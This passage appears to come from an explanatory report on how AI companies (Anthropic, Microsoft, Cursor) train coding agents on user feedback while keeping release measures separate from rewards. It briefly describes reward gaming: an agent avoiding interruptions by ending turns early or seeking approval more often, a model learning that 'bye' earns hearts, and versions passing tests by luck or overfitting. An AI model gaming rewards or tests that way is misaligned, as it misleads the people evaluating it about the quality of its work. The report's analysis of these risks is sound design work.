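| Later repairs, and expert review of accepted work | Measurement | Inference |

Interruptions are the user reaction that most resembles an operator's takeover, but Anthropic found that many of them aren't corrections. Penalising the action just before an interruption would therefore often penalise good work. An agent trained with this penalty could also reduce interruptions by ending its turns early or asking for approval more often. None of the training methods described here uses such a penalty, so these risks remain untested.

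Microsoft almost fully separates the training signal from the measures it uses to judge new versions. A language model grades the edits that GitHub Copilot's model proposes during training, and Microsoft uses acceptances, dismissals and the amount of code that users keep to decide whether a new version is good enough to release. When an early version reduced both acceptances and the amount of code kept, Microsoft responded with more training on code completion. The drawback is that the grader only approximates what users want. The separation is also incomplete, because Microsoft uses recorded reactions to build one of the tests that help it choose between versions.

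The measure has to be of a different kind from the reward, because keeping some users' reactions out of the training data would not be enough. Those reactions would show whether the model had learned quirks of particular users, but if "bye" earns hearts from the users in the training data, it will probably earn them from everyone else too.

Even a separate measure can lose its value if a company uses it often enough to choose between versions. At one version every five hours, Cursor could put more than 30 versions a week through the same tests, and some would pass by luck or because they happen to suit those tests. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes two precautions. The company replaces the tasks in CursorBench every few months, and it looks for consistent changes across several measures of live use instead of maximising one. A further precaution, again an inference,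 would be to keep at least one measure, such as a monthly expert review of a random sample of accepted work, out of release decisions.
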